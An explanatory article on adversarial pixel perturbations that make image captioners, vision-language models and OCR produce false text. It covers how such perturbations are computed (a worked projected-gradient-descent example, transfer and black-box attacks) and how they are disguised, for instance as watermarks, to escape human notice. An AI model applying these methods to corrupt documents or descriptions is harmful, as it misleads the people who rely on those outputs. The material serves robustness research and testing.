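# Adversarial image perturbations that change captions and OCR output without visible change

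## How models turn pixels into text, and why small changes can mislead them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. In a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to notice, yet cause a captioner (a model that writes a description of an image) to describe a different scene. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a stop sign, which the captioning model Show-and-Tell described as "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road." They then took the caption "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" from another photograph and computed a slight change to the stop sign photograph's pixel values that made the model produce that caption. The model's second- and third-ranked captions for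 the changed photograph also described brown teddy bears on beds.

Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into machine-readable text, is vulnerable to the same kind of interference. The aim is to make the software transcribe words that are not on the page. How such a change works depends on how the software converts pixels into words.

### From pixels to words

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually integers from 0 to 255. A captioner processes this grid in two stages. An image encoder condenses the grid into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. A decoder then produces a sentence from the embedding, one word at a time. At each step it scores every word in its vocabulary, outputs a high-scoring one and adds that word to its input for the next step, until it produces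 an end marker. In Show-and-Tell, the encoder is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the picture to detect edges, textures and shapes. The decoder is a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the sentence so far.

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, keep this layout with a much larger decoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an image encoder produces an embedding, a projection module converts it into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes its answer from the converted embedding and the user's prompt. In the four open models that Zini and colleagues examined, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), yet everything the language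 model receives about the picture passes through it. They altered a photograph of a military tank, using only the encoder to compute the changes, and Granite-Vision-3.2-2B then described an ambulance.

In a classic OCR pipeline, one component finds the blocks and lines of text on the page, and another recognises the characters in each line. Many recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each narrow slice of the line, the recogniser gives a probability to every character and to a "blank". The software then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that the slice readings c, c, blank, a, t, t become "cat". *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that CTC treats its outputs as independent of one another. It therefore doesn't use the fact that "cat" is a more likely word than "cqt", unless the pipeline adds a separate spelling step.

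End-to-end document models convert a whole page image into text without separate stages, often adding markup for headings and tables. Donut and Nougat were early examples, and GOT-OCR2.0 and DeepSeek-OCR are later ones. DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page of thousands of text tokens (words or pieces of words) into hundreds of visual tokens, from which a decoder writes the transcription. Architecturally, these models are VLMs whose "caption" is the full text of the page. They use learned language patterns that CTC lacks, which help with smudged print but can also lead them to produce fluent words with little support in the image.

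### What attackers may change and what they know

Researchers normally limit how much any single pixel value may change. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is written ε (epsilon). With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. For the tank, Zini and colleagues allowed 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. Whether a person notices the change depends on the picture as well as the budget.

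An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, whereas a targeted attack seeks one that the attacker chose, such as the teddy bear. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel value would move the output. Zini and colleagues assume this much access to the encoder because many competitive VLMs are free to download. A black-box attacker has no such access. In the extreme case that Sun and colleagues study, the attacker submits images to an OCR service and sees only the text it returns. A black-box attacker can also compute the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it works on the closed one too. If it does, researchers say that the perturbation transfers.

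### Origins in image classification

The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered in this way. They showed that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the period, labelled some photographs as ostriches after the alteration. General sensitivity to noise does not explain the effect, because a network still classified 51% of images correctly under heavy random noise but none under noise computed to mislead it. Other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, also misclassified the altered images.

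Transfer was hard to explain with the theories of the time, which blamed overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, meaning that their outputs might jump erratically between one input and the next. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) asked why several erratic networks should mislabel the same picture, and often agree on the wrong label. They proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear formulas.

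### How tiny changes add up

A simple classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the products, with a high total meaning "dog". If x is the image and w the list of weights, the score is w·x, and adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε·sign(w). With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the score then rises by ε × m × n.

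A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every value moves by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but together they add about 5.9. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, that is enough to raise the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%.

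Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. Most contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values: 0.01 × 1/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. That would move the 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The computed pattern is stronger by a factor of about 388, which is the square root of 150,528, although no single pixel value has moved any further. A slightly grainy photograph therefore tends to get the same caption as a clean one. The gap widens with the size of the image:

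| Image (pixels) | Values | Shift, all changes aligned | Typical shift, random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 55 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 388 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 123 | 0.07 | 1,774 |

The table keeps the weights at 0.01 throughout, which may make the argument look stronger than it is, since a classifier for larger images may well have smaller weights. The ratio is more reliable because it depends only on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights, not on how large they are. Weights that follow a bell curve would lower it by about a fifth.

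Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where the formula is exact. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was large, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, though people can still read digits changed by that much. For deep networks, they replaced the sign of the weights with the sign of the gradient. A single step with a budget of 0.007 then changed how GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, labelled an image. Once GoogLeNet has rescaled the pixel values, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

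### Where the linear argument falls short

Many deep networks are linear only in pieces, following one linear formula within a small region of possible images and another across the border. Read strictly, the linear explanation requires the original and altered images to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the two images lay in different regions, and that the path in the adversarial direction crossed more borders than paths in random directions did. The paper treats the assumption as falsified. That seems right for the strict version, but a path can cross many borders between regions whose slopes are almost equal, and the one-step recipe does work on deep networks. A looser version survives, in which a network is often close enough to linear over short distances for small changes to add up.

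Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a shallow, linear-style classifier on altered digits that both got wrong, and found that the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. They took this as a sign that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, but conceded that it does not explain every shared mistake. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but proposed an alternative based on the position of the boundary between classes.

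The arithmetic shows that small changes can add up if the weights respond to them. It does not explain why training would leave a network with a strong response to patterns that mean nothing to a person, and counting the network's linear pieces would not explain it either.

### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns help to predict the label. Training rewards accuracy, and a faint texture that tends to appear with cats is as useful for that as ears or a tail.

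"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines non-robust features for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image, shifted so that its average over the data is zero. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst change to each image that the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It helps predict the label in ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong class.

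Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked another class at random, perturbed the picture until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, against 95.3% for a classifier with normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new classifier still reached 43.7%. Almost nothing except the perturbations connected the label "cat" with real cats, so the perturbations must have contained something also found in real photographs of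 cats.

If this account is right, perturbations should transfer between networks, because networks that learn from similar pictures will pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. Perturbations made against the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled set.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account but describes the contrast usefully. Robust features have distinguishable edges and meaningful combinations of colours, while non-robust features look like noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because our eyesight is not sharp enough, or because we do not take in fine detail spread over a whole image. However, the line between human and machine vision may be less sharp than this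 implies. The same paper describes tests in which people were shown adversarial images made by two methods and agreed with the machine's labels well above chance.

Some perturbations, however, use no predictive feature at all. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured it. They trained four further copies of each network from different random starting points. A perturbation that manipulates a real feature of the data should affect the copies too. If it affects only the attacked network, it exploits a flaw specific to that network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug. Because bugs do not transfer to other networks, they are nearly useless to an attacker who must work through a surrogate. At small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations were bugs, while at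 larger ones most used features. Bugs are also fragile. When the researchers deliberately built perturbations that would not transfer, ordinary flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts restored the correct label in about 86% of cases, whereas standard perturbations kept their false label about 95% of the time.

These experiments all used classifiers, but captioners use the same sort of network to encode images. Show-and-Tell's encoder, for example, is Inception-v3, which also serves as a classifier. It is therefore reasonable to expect its embedding to shift for the same reasons, though it is harder to predict what the decoder will then write.

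### Why a sentence is not a label

A classifier picks one item from a fixed list, so anyone can tell whether an attack worked. A captioner assigns its probability to a whole sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of the words in order:

P(sentence | image) = P(word 1 | image) × P(word 2 | image, word 1) × P(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

If a model assigns each word in a ten-word sentence a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.35. An attacker who wants one exact caption has to make every word the most probable choice at its position. Chen and colleagues note that if each caption counted as a class, there could be more classes than training images, and many classes would express the same meaning in different words.

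They also tested whether fooling the encoder as a classifier is enough to control the caption. They perturbed 800 photographs with two standard classification attacks, and Inception-v3 gave every one the wrong label they had chosen. They then gave the perturbed pictures to Show-and-Tell and counted a success if the caption contained any word for the chosen class or for a broader category up to five levels above it, such as "food" for broccoli. Even so, the two attacks succeeded in only 34.5% and 22.4% of cases. A likely reason is that a wrong label requires changing only part of what the encoder computes, and the decoder also uses the rest. Zini and colleagues instead pull the entire embedding towards that of another picture, which leaves the language model with less information about the original scene.

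The dependence of each word on the earlier ones can also help an attacker. Once a decoder has written "A brown teddy bear", it is more likely to continue with a bed than with the side of a road, whatever the pixels contain. End-to-end page readers work the same way, so one early error can corrupt much of the text that follows. In a CTC recogniser, errors tend to stay local because a wrong character does not affect the choice of the next.

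An attacker may need to change only a small part of the text. Changing one letter turns "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" into "The patient is now allergic to penicillin", but barely lowers a text similarity score. Sun and colleagues score two strings by the ratio 2M/(a + b), where M is the number of characters in matching blocks and a and b are the lengths of the strings. Here 40 of 41 characters match, so the ratio is 0.98, where 1 means identical. Their strict criterion for a successful untargeted attack is a ratio of 0.05 or less, so this change would count as a failed attack. A page of gibberish could meet the criterion, even though anyone who opened the file would see that something had gone wrong.

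## What "without visible change" means and how it is measured

The attacks on the stop sign and the tank count as hidden only if the picture looks the same to a person afterwards. Researchers rarely test this with people, and usually assume that a low enough budget keeps the change out of sight. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven attacks on commercial models at a default budget of 16/255, and describes adversarial perturbations in general as "human-imperceptible". *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) uses the same budget against open VLMs and says that the altered photo looks like the original, citing the budget and a signal-to-noise figure in support.

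"No visible change" can mean three things, and a cap on how much each pixel can change does not directly measure any of them. It can mean that a viewer notices nothing, or that a viewer notices some noise but still sees a stop sign or reads the same sentence. It can also mean that someone busy with an ordinary task would not become suspicious, even if they might notice the change when asked to look for it.

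### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose an image has n pixel values and a perturbation changes value number i by δᵢ. Researchers summarise all these changes in a single number, called a norm:

- The maximum-change norm, L∞, is the largest |δᵢ|. The budget ε is a cap on this norm.
- The L1 norm is the sum of all |δᵢ|. Dividing it by n gives the average change per value.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all δᵢ². Dividing it by √n gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, an average that gives large changes extra weight.
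- The L0 norm is the number of values that changed, by however much.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the RMS change in decibels. For an ordinary 8-bit image,

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMS change)

A higher PSNR means a closer copy, and halving the RMS change adds about 6 dB. If every value moves by the full budget, the RMS change equals the budget, which gives the lowest PSNR that the budget permits:

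| Budget | Lowest PSNR | Largest gap it can open between two identical neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48 dB | 2 levels |
| 4/255 | 36 dB | 8 levels |
| 8/255 | 30 dB | 16 levels |
| 16/255 | 24 dB | 32 levels |

The budget of 0.05 that turned the tank into an ambulance permits a PSNR as low as 26 dB.

Two attacks with the same cap can change an image by different amounts. Liu and Lao's images have a PSNR of about 25.2 dB, which corresponds to an RMS change of 14 levels under a cap of 16, so nearly every value has moved almost as far as the cap allows. Nie and colleagues report a normalised L1 size of 0.037 for their own attack at 16/255. If that is the average change on a scale from 0 to 1, values move by about 9 levels on average.

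Such differences affect what people see. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), online workers judged whether photographs of faces had been digitally altered, with 110 workers for each attack. Every attack was allowed a magnitude of up to 16, but one averaged 4.4 and another 11.6. The workers' majority verdict was right for 55% of the images altered by the first attack and 95% of those altered by the second.

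PSNR averages the error over all pixels and ignores where the changes are. A white page of a million pixels with a black square of 10 by 10 pixels in the middle has a PSNR of 40 dB compared with the blank page. This is better than the 36 dB of full-strength noise at 4/255, yet anyone would see the square.

### The same noise on fur, sky and paper

Neighbouring pixels in fur, gravel or foliage often differ by tens of levels, so a change of a few levels is hard to see. A clear sky or a painted wall has no such variation to hide it. At 1/255, noise is very hard to see on either kind of surface. At 4/255, a textured photograph looks unchanged, but a smooth sky may show a faint grain up close. At 8/255, the sky starts to look mottled, though the noise may still be invisible in fur. At 16/255, two neighbouring pixels of the same blue can end up 32 levels apart, an eighth of the full range, and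 even textured areas can look grainy. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that small changes can look larger in dark regions.

These descriptions apply only if the grain is even, but a computed perturbation often has a shape. *VEAttack* (2025) reproduces an image made with M-Attack, one of the seven attacks that Nie and colleagues compare, and points out word-shaped marks in the sky. Because the paper promotes a competing method, its example may be unusually bad. Still, viewers can more easily attribute grain to a cheap camera than they can faint lettering.

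Perturbations are hardest to hide on pages of text, because most of the page is flat and white. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, argue that perturbations from the standard attacks would be obvious enough on a clean page to make readers suspicious. A white pixel is already at 255, so it can only get darker. With a budget of 16/255, changes meant to brighten the paper are lost, and those that darken it leave pale grey specks with a value of 239. If half the changes are lost, the PSNR rises from 24 to 27 dB. By that measure the page is closer to its original than a photograph with the full noise, although the noise on the page is easier to see.

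Chen and Xu therefore disguised the noise as a watermark by allowing changes only inside a watermark's outline, where readers expect a grey pattern. In one version, they kept only the changes that darken a pixel, because brightening has no effect on white paper and makes the letters fuzzy. The specks alone were too sparse to form a convincing watermark, so in another version they first placed a pale watermark behind the text. Readers can see the result, but Chen and Xu claim that people ignore watermarks because they are so used to them.

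### Whether people notice the noise

Two studies from 2025 asked people to identify perturbed images, though neither used perturbations made to fool a VLM. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise intended to stop others from training an image generator on a person's photographs. Twenty-six volunteers compared original and altered faces side by side, with 30 pairs for each perturbation budget, and said which image was perturbed or that both were the same. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) used photographs of birds, perturbed to fool classifiers. Each of 330 participants looked at 50 images and judged whether each one had been perturbed.

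*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, always with the original on the left. The participants rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (perceptible and annoying).

| Budget | Faces: viewers who picked the altered image | Birds: viewers who spotted the perturbation | Pose images: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
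| 1/255 | not tested | few | below 2 |
| 2/255 | not tested | a minority | below 2 |
| 4/255 | 35% | more than half | below 2 |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | over 80% | below 2 |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | not tested | above 2.5 |

The results for 4/255 and 8/255 vary partly because the tasks differed. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants an example at 8/255 beforehand. Each participant also saw every photograph in five versions, from clean to 8/255, and could learn what the clean one looked like. That probably made the noise easier to spot than in a single unfamiliar image.

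The 35% score for faces also doesn't establish that the changes were invisible. The h-space study treats it as chance level because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered image, so "the same" was always wrong, and volunteers who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero. The reported error rate combines those answers with wrong picks, so a score of 35% could mean that everyone guessed or that some people saw a difference.

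The evidence is clearer at 16/255, where viewers who had the original beside the altered face found the change nearly nine times out of ten. That rate is hard to reconcile with calling the change "imperceptible". Redgrave and Czajka consider even 8/255 perhaps too easy to notice for a truly successful attack. Changes made to fool VLMs might be somewhat easier or harder to notice at the same budget, since visibility depends on the pattern of the noise as well as its size.

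Attackers probably use the 16/255 convention because they need the larger budget to succeed reliably. *VEAttack* notes that black-box methods often require heavy noise to transfer, and the attacks that Nie and colleagues compare succeed less often at smaller budgets. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) similarly observed that attacks on classifiers produce visible artefacts when the network is robust and the attacker wants reliable results.

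The results of such studies also depend on who takes part and how carefully they look. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a stricter procedure for testing attacks that do not cap pixel changes. Participants must first pass a colour-vision test and a comprehension check, and extra images later test whether they are still paying attention. They give ratings on a continuous scale, because a yes-or-no answer would not distinguish an invisible change from one that is barely convincing.

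### Whether people still see the same content

A viewer can notice the noise and still be sure what the picture shows. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), researchers changed a limited share of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, with no tight cap on how much each could change. A group of 203 people named 95% of the altered digits correctly, while another group of 74 had named 95.3% of unaltered ones correctly. The experiment shows that the digits stayed legible, but not that the alterations were hard to see.

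Time pressure makes people easier to mislead. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes such as cat and dog. The perturbations pushed each image towards the wrong class. The researchers chose a budget of 32/255 so that the changes would be noticeable. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but no longer matched the picture. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the perturbed images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the controls. The pattern therefore misled people somewhat more than the same amount of noise alone.

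Elsayed and colleagues held that these perturbations generally would not change what a person sees with unlimited time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the cat and dog test on about 50 people without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with a flipped control. Most people still named the animal correctly, but the budget of 32/255 was large enough to reduce accuracy somewhat. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may simply have covered details that help tell a cat from a dog.

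The main experiments used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and gave participants no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and chose the copy that looked more like one of those classes. For example, they might be asked which of two copies of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the copy perturbed towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

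The human effect was statistically reliable and grew with the budget. However, it is a bias in a forced choice, which does not show whether people noticed the noise or mistook the omelette for a cat. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. This is the most favourable evidence for an attacker who wants a captioner and a person to disagree about a photograph, because the person still sees the same content at budgets where the noise may well be visible.

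### Whether people become suspicious

In the detection studies, researchers told people that some images had been altered and asked them to find the changes. Someone scrolling past a product photo or opening a scanned invoice gets no warning and usually has no original to compare it with, so detection rates in ordinary use are probably lower than those in the table, perhaps much lower.

People who notice the noise may still not become suspicious. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that an observer might dismiss a perturbation as a harmless imaging artefact, and people do see plenty of badly compressed pictures. Chen and Xu rely on the same tolerance when they turn noise into a watermark. Both ideas are plausible, but a test of whether people can detect the noise cannot confirm them. To test them, an experiment would need to have people use perturbed images for an unrelated task, such as approving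 invoices, and only afterwards ask whether anything looked wrong.

People can also become suspicious of an image later, once the model has made a mistake. Redgrave and Czajka argue that with a perturbation of 8/255, even untrained operators could usually work out why a system had failed, because they would see the noise when they looked at the image again. They consider smaller perturbations more dangerous because operators would have a wrong output and no visible cause. This safeguard only works if someone has reason to doubt the model's output and opens the image.

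## How tests produce or imitate these perturbations

A perturbation budget doesn't specify the direction in which to change each pixel value. To see how a captioner or text reader behaves under attack, researchers can compute a direction that damages its output. To answer other questions, they can leave the image unchanged and feed false text to the system that relies on the captioner, or damage the image at random with noise, blur or compression.

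### Optimised perturbations

An optimised attack needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. If the attacker has a captioner's gradients and wants one particular caption, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of that caption's probability:

L = −log P(word 1 | image) − log P(word 2 | image, word 1) − …

The loss is zero if the model is certain of every word, and it grows as any of the words becomes less likely.

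Attackers without this access usually work with embeddings. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form of targeted attack. The attacker runs the altered image and a picture of the target scene through several open image encoders, and changes the altered image until its embeddings resemble those of the target. An untargeted attack can do the reverse, as in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which pushes an image's embeddings away from those of the original picture and its description. When the only feedback is text, Sun and colleagues estimate the gradient by comparing the transcriptions of slightly different images.

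Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for lowering such a loss within a budget. It turns the single step of Goodfellow and colleagues into a loop of three operations:

1. Step: move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss, according to the gradient at the current image.
2. Clip to the budget: if a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit.
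3. Clip to valid pixels: if a value is below 0 or above 255, move it back into that range.

If x is the original image and xₜ the image after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = clip( clip( xₜ − α·sign(∇L(xₜ)), x − ε, x + ε ), 0, 255 )

Take a grey image with just two pixels, whose values are 100 and 252. The budget is 8 and the step size is 6. Let u and v be the changes to the first and second pixel, and suppose that the loss is

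L = 40 − 2u − 10v + uv

The gradient is v − 2 for the first pixel and u − 10 for the second. Both are negative at the start, so brightening either pixel lowers the loss.

| Step | Gradient | After the step | After the budget clip | After the valid-pixel clip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 100, 252 | 40 |
| 1 | −2, −10 | 106, 258 | 106, 258 | 106, 255 | 16 |
| 2 | +1, −4 | 100, 261 | 100, 260 | 100, 255 | 10 |
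| 3 | +1, −10 | 94, 261 | 94, 260 | 94, 255 | 4 |
| 4 | +1, −16 | 88, 261 | 92, 260 | 92, 255 | 2 |

In step 1, the second pixel stays within its budget but goes past 255. Brightening it also changes the gradient of the first pixel from −2 to +1, so PGD then darkens the first pixel until it reaches 92, the lowest value the budget allows. A single step of size 8 would have ended at 108 and 255, with a loss of 18. PGD finds the lowest loss within the limits in this example, but it isn't guaranteed to do so with a real network.

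Zhang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255, as do Xie, Bie and colleagues in *Chain of Attack*. However, Zhang and colleagues treat 8/255 as an average and allow larger changes in the parts of the picture that matter most to its description. With their default settings, a pixel given twice the average weight may change by up to 14.4/255. Their pseudocode does not clip pixels to valid values, although the software that saves the image would have to.

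When an attack fails, a harmful perturbation may still exist within the budget. Shahgir and colleagues found that one existing attack succeeded in 61.6% of cases after 300 steps from a random start. When a trained network supplied the starting perturbation, the same attack reached 63.4% after only 50 steps. They also note that success rates for such attacks can keep rising beyond 1,000 steps. A reported success rate is therefore closer to a minimum than to the worst case. Testing a defence also requires an attack designed to get around it.

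### Output substitution

Many systems use a captioner or an OCR engine as one component. An accounts program might read an invoice with OCR, extract the total and schedule a payment. A tester can change "Amount due: 1,200" to "Amount due: 7,200" in the OCR output without altering the invoice image. If the program then pays 7,200, none of its checks caught the false transcription.

Output substitution takes little compute and needs no gradients, but it assumes that an attack has already succeeded. It might show that false totals get past the program's checks 60% of the time, but it doesn't measure how often an attack on the pixels produces a false total. If that happens in 5% of attempts, about 3% of attempts would lead to a wrong payment.

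The multiplication also assumes that the tester's false text resembles what real attacks produce. If attacks mostly produce gibberish, a tester who substitutes plausible totals will overestimate the danger, because the program may reject gibberish. Testers can address this by replaying false text that a pixel attack actually produced. The method also can't test a VLM that answers directly from the image embedding, because there is no intermediate text to replace.

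### Random corruption

Noise, blur and compression imitate poor cameras, worn scanners and messaging apps that shrink photos. Tests with them measure reliability under ordinary conditions, but reveal little about the worst case, because random changes mostly cancel out while computed ones add up.

Trying more random patterns doesn't help much. Even if each value in a 224 by 224 colour image could only go up or down by the full budget, the number of possible patterns would have more than 45,000 digits. A captioner that passes on a thousand noisy copies of a photograph has been tested on almost none of them. A failure is more informative than a pass because if plain noise already changes the caption, an attacker hardly needs to optimise the perturbation.

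### A study that alters text, boxes and pixels

In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen and Le (2025) combine elements of all three approaches. They test models that extract information from documents after an OCR engine has read them. Their main target, LayoutLMv3, receives the recognised words, the position of the box around each piece of text, and the page image.

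The researchers used four datasets: FUNSD (scanned forms), CORD and SROIE (receipts), and DocVQA (questions about document pages). They replaced 10% of the text characters at random and moved the bounding boxes around the text either at random or with projected gradient descent (PGD). The pixel changes were much cruder. When a box moved, the pixels inside it moved too, and in one scenario the researchers also added an effect such as blur, noise or shadow.

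To keep the page plausible, they required each moved box to have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.6 with the original. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box 100 pixels wide can slide 25 pixels sideways before its IoU falls to 0.6 (75/125). A stricter limit of 0.9 would allow only about 5 pixels.

The table shows how many points LayoutLMv3's score dropped when the researchers altered whole lines of text. For forms and receipts, the score is F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. For DocVQA, it measures how closely the answers match the correct text. Where there are two numbers, the first is the drop when the boxes were moved at random, and the second is the drop when they were moved by PGD.

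| What changes | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.9 / 13.3 | 1.3 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Boxes and pixels | 16.2 / 13.2 | 3.1 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Boxes and pixels, with an added effect | 17.8 / 14.4 | 3.1 / 5.2 | 0.4 / 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Text | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| Boxes and text | 16.6 / 22.8 | 11.7 / 11.8 | 23.0 / 26.1 | 35.8 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.9 / 29.2 | 13.2 / 18.4 | 23.4 / 28.2 | 35.4 |

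The text-only row is a case of output substitution, since the image and boxes are unchanged. False characters lowered the model's DocVQA score by 34.5 points, while moving the boxes made almost no difference. The size of the drop also depends on the kind of false text. In Nguyen and Le's tests, replacing characters at random lowered scores by 7.3 points on FUNSD and 7.1 on CORD, while adding accent-like Unicode marks to the letters lowered them by 16.8 and 22.4.

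The box results show that random changes can greatly understate the worst case. With the IoU limit at 0.9, random shifts lowered the FUNSD score by only 0.5 points, while PGD lowered it by 6.5. But when the pixels moved with the boxes, random shifts did more damage on FUNSD than PGD did, so PGD had clearly not found the worst case there.

The damage also varied widely between models. Nguyen and Le computed perturbations on LayoutLMv3 and applied them to other models. On FUNSD, changing boxes, pixels and text together lowered LayoutLMv2's score by 55.5 points but ERNIE-Layout's by only 6.7.

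The study measures how much document models depend on correct OCR output, which an attacker would still need a way to corrupt. It does not show that perturbing a page image could cause such errors, because PGD acted on the model's representation of the box positions, not on pixel values, and no scenario changed pixels alone.

### What a faithful pixel test includes

A perturbation starts as a grid of decimal numbers in the attacker's program. Other software then rounds, compresses and resizes the image before it reaches a deployed model, and each operation can weaken the attack.

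- **8-bit rounding.** Image files normally store whole numbers, so a change of 0.4 levels to a value of 120 disappears when the file is saved.
- **JPEG.** This format saves space by storing fine patterns less precisely, which can erase part of a perturbation. It can also enlarge one. Sun and colleagues warn that after decoding, some pixels may differ from the original by more than the budget. They therefore state whether they measured each change before or after compression.
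- **Resizing.** Suppose that neighbouring pixels change by +8 and −8 in a chequerboard pattern. If the software halves the image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, the changes cancel exactly.
- **Tiling.** Some models cut large images into pieces. Sun and colleagues ran DeepSeek-OCR with a 1,024-pixel view of the whole page and 640-pixel crops, so the same letter can reach the model at two scales.

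The pipeline that Sun and colleagues test rounds the pixel values of every query, compresses it as a JPEG at quality 95 and splits it into tiles. A test that feeds decimal pixel values straight into the model shows that the model is vulnerable, but not that the attack would survive an upload.

The prompt can also matter, because a perturbation might change the reply to "Describe this image" but not the reply to a specific question. In one example from Nie and colleagues, six commercial models gave answers that fitted the target, a market scene, both when describing the altered image and when answering questions about it. One chosen example can't show how often a perturbation works across prompts, so a test should run every image under several prompts and report the results for each.

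A test also needs results for the unaltered images. On questions about text in images, Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 64.2% for the open model LLaVA and 56.2% for another, Kimi-VL. The rates for clean images were 51.2% and 8.0%, so the attack affected Kimi-VL more, adding 48 points to its rate and 13 to LLaVA's. Zhang and colleagues say they count only answers that were right before the attack and wrong after it, but clean images would then score zero, so the table probably counts every wrong answer.

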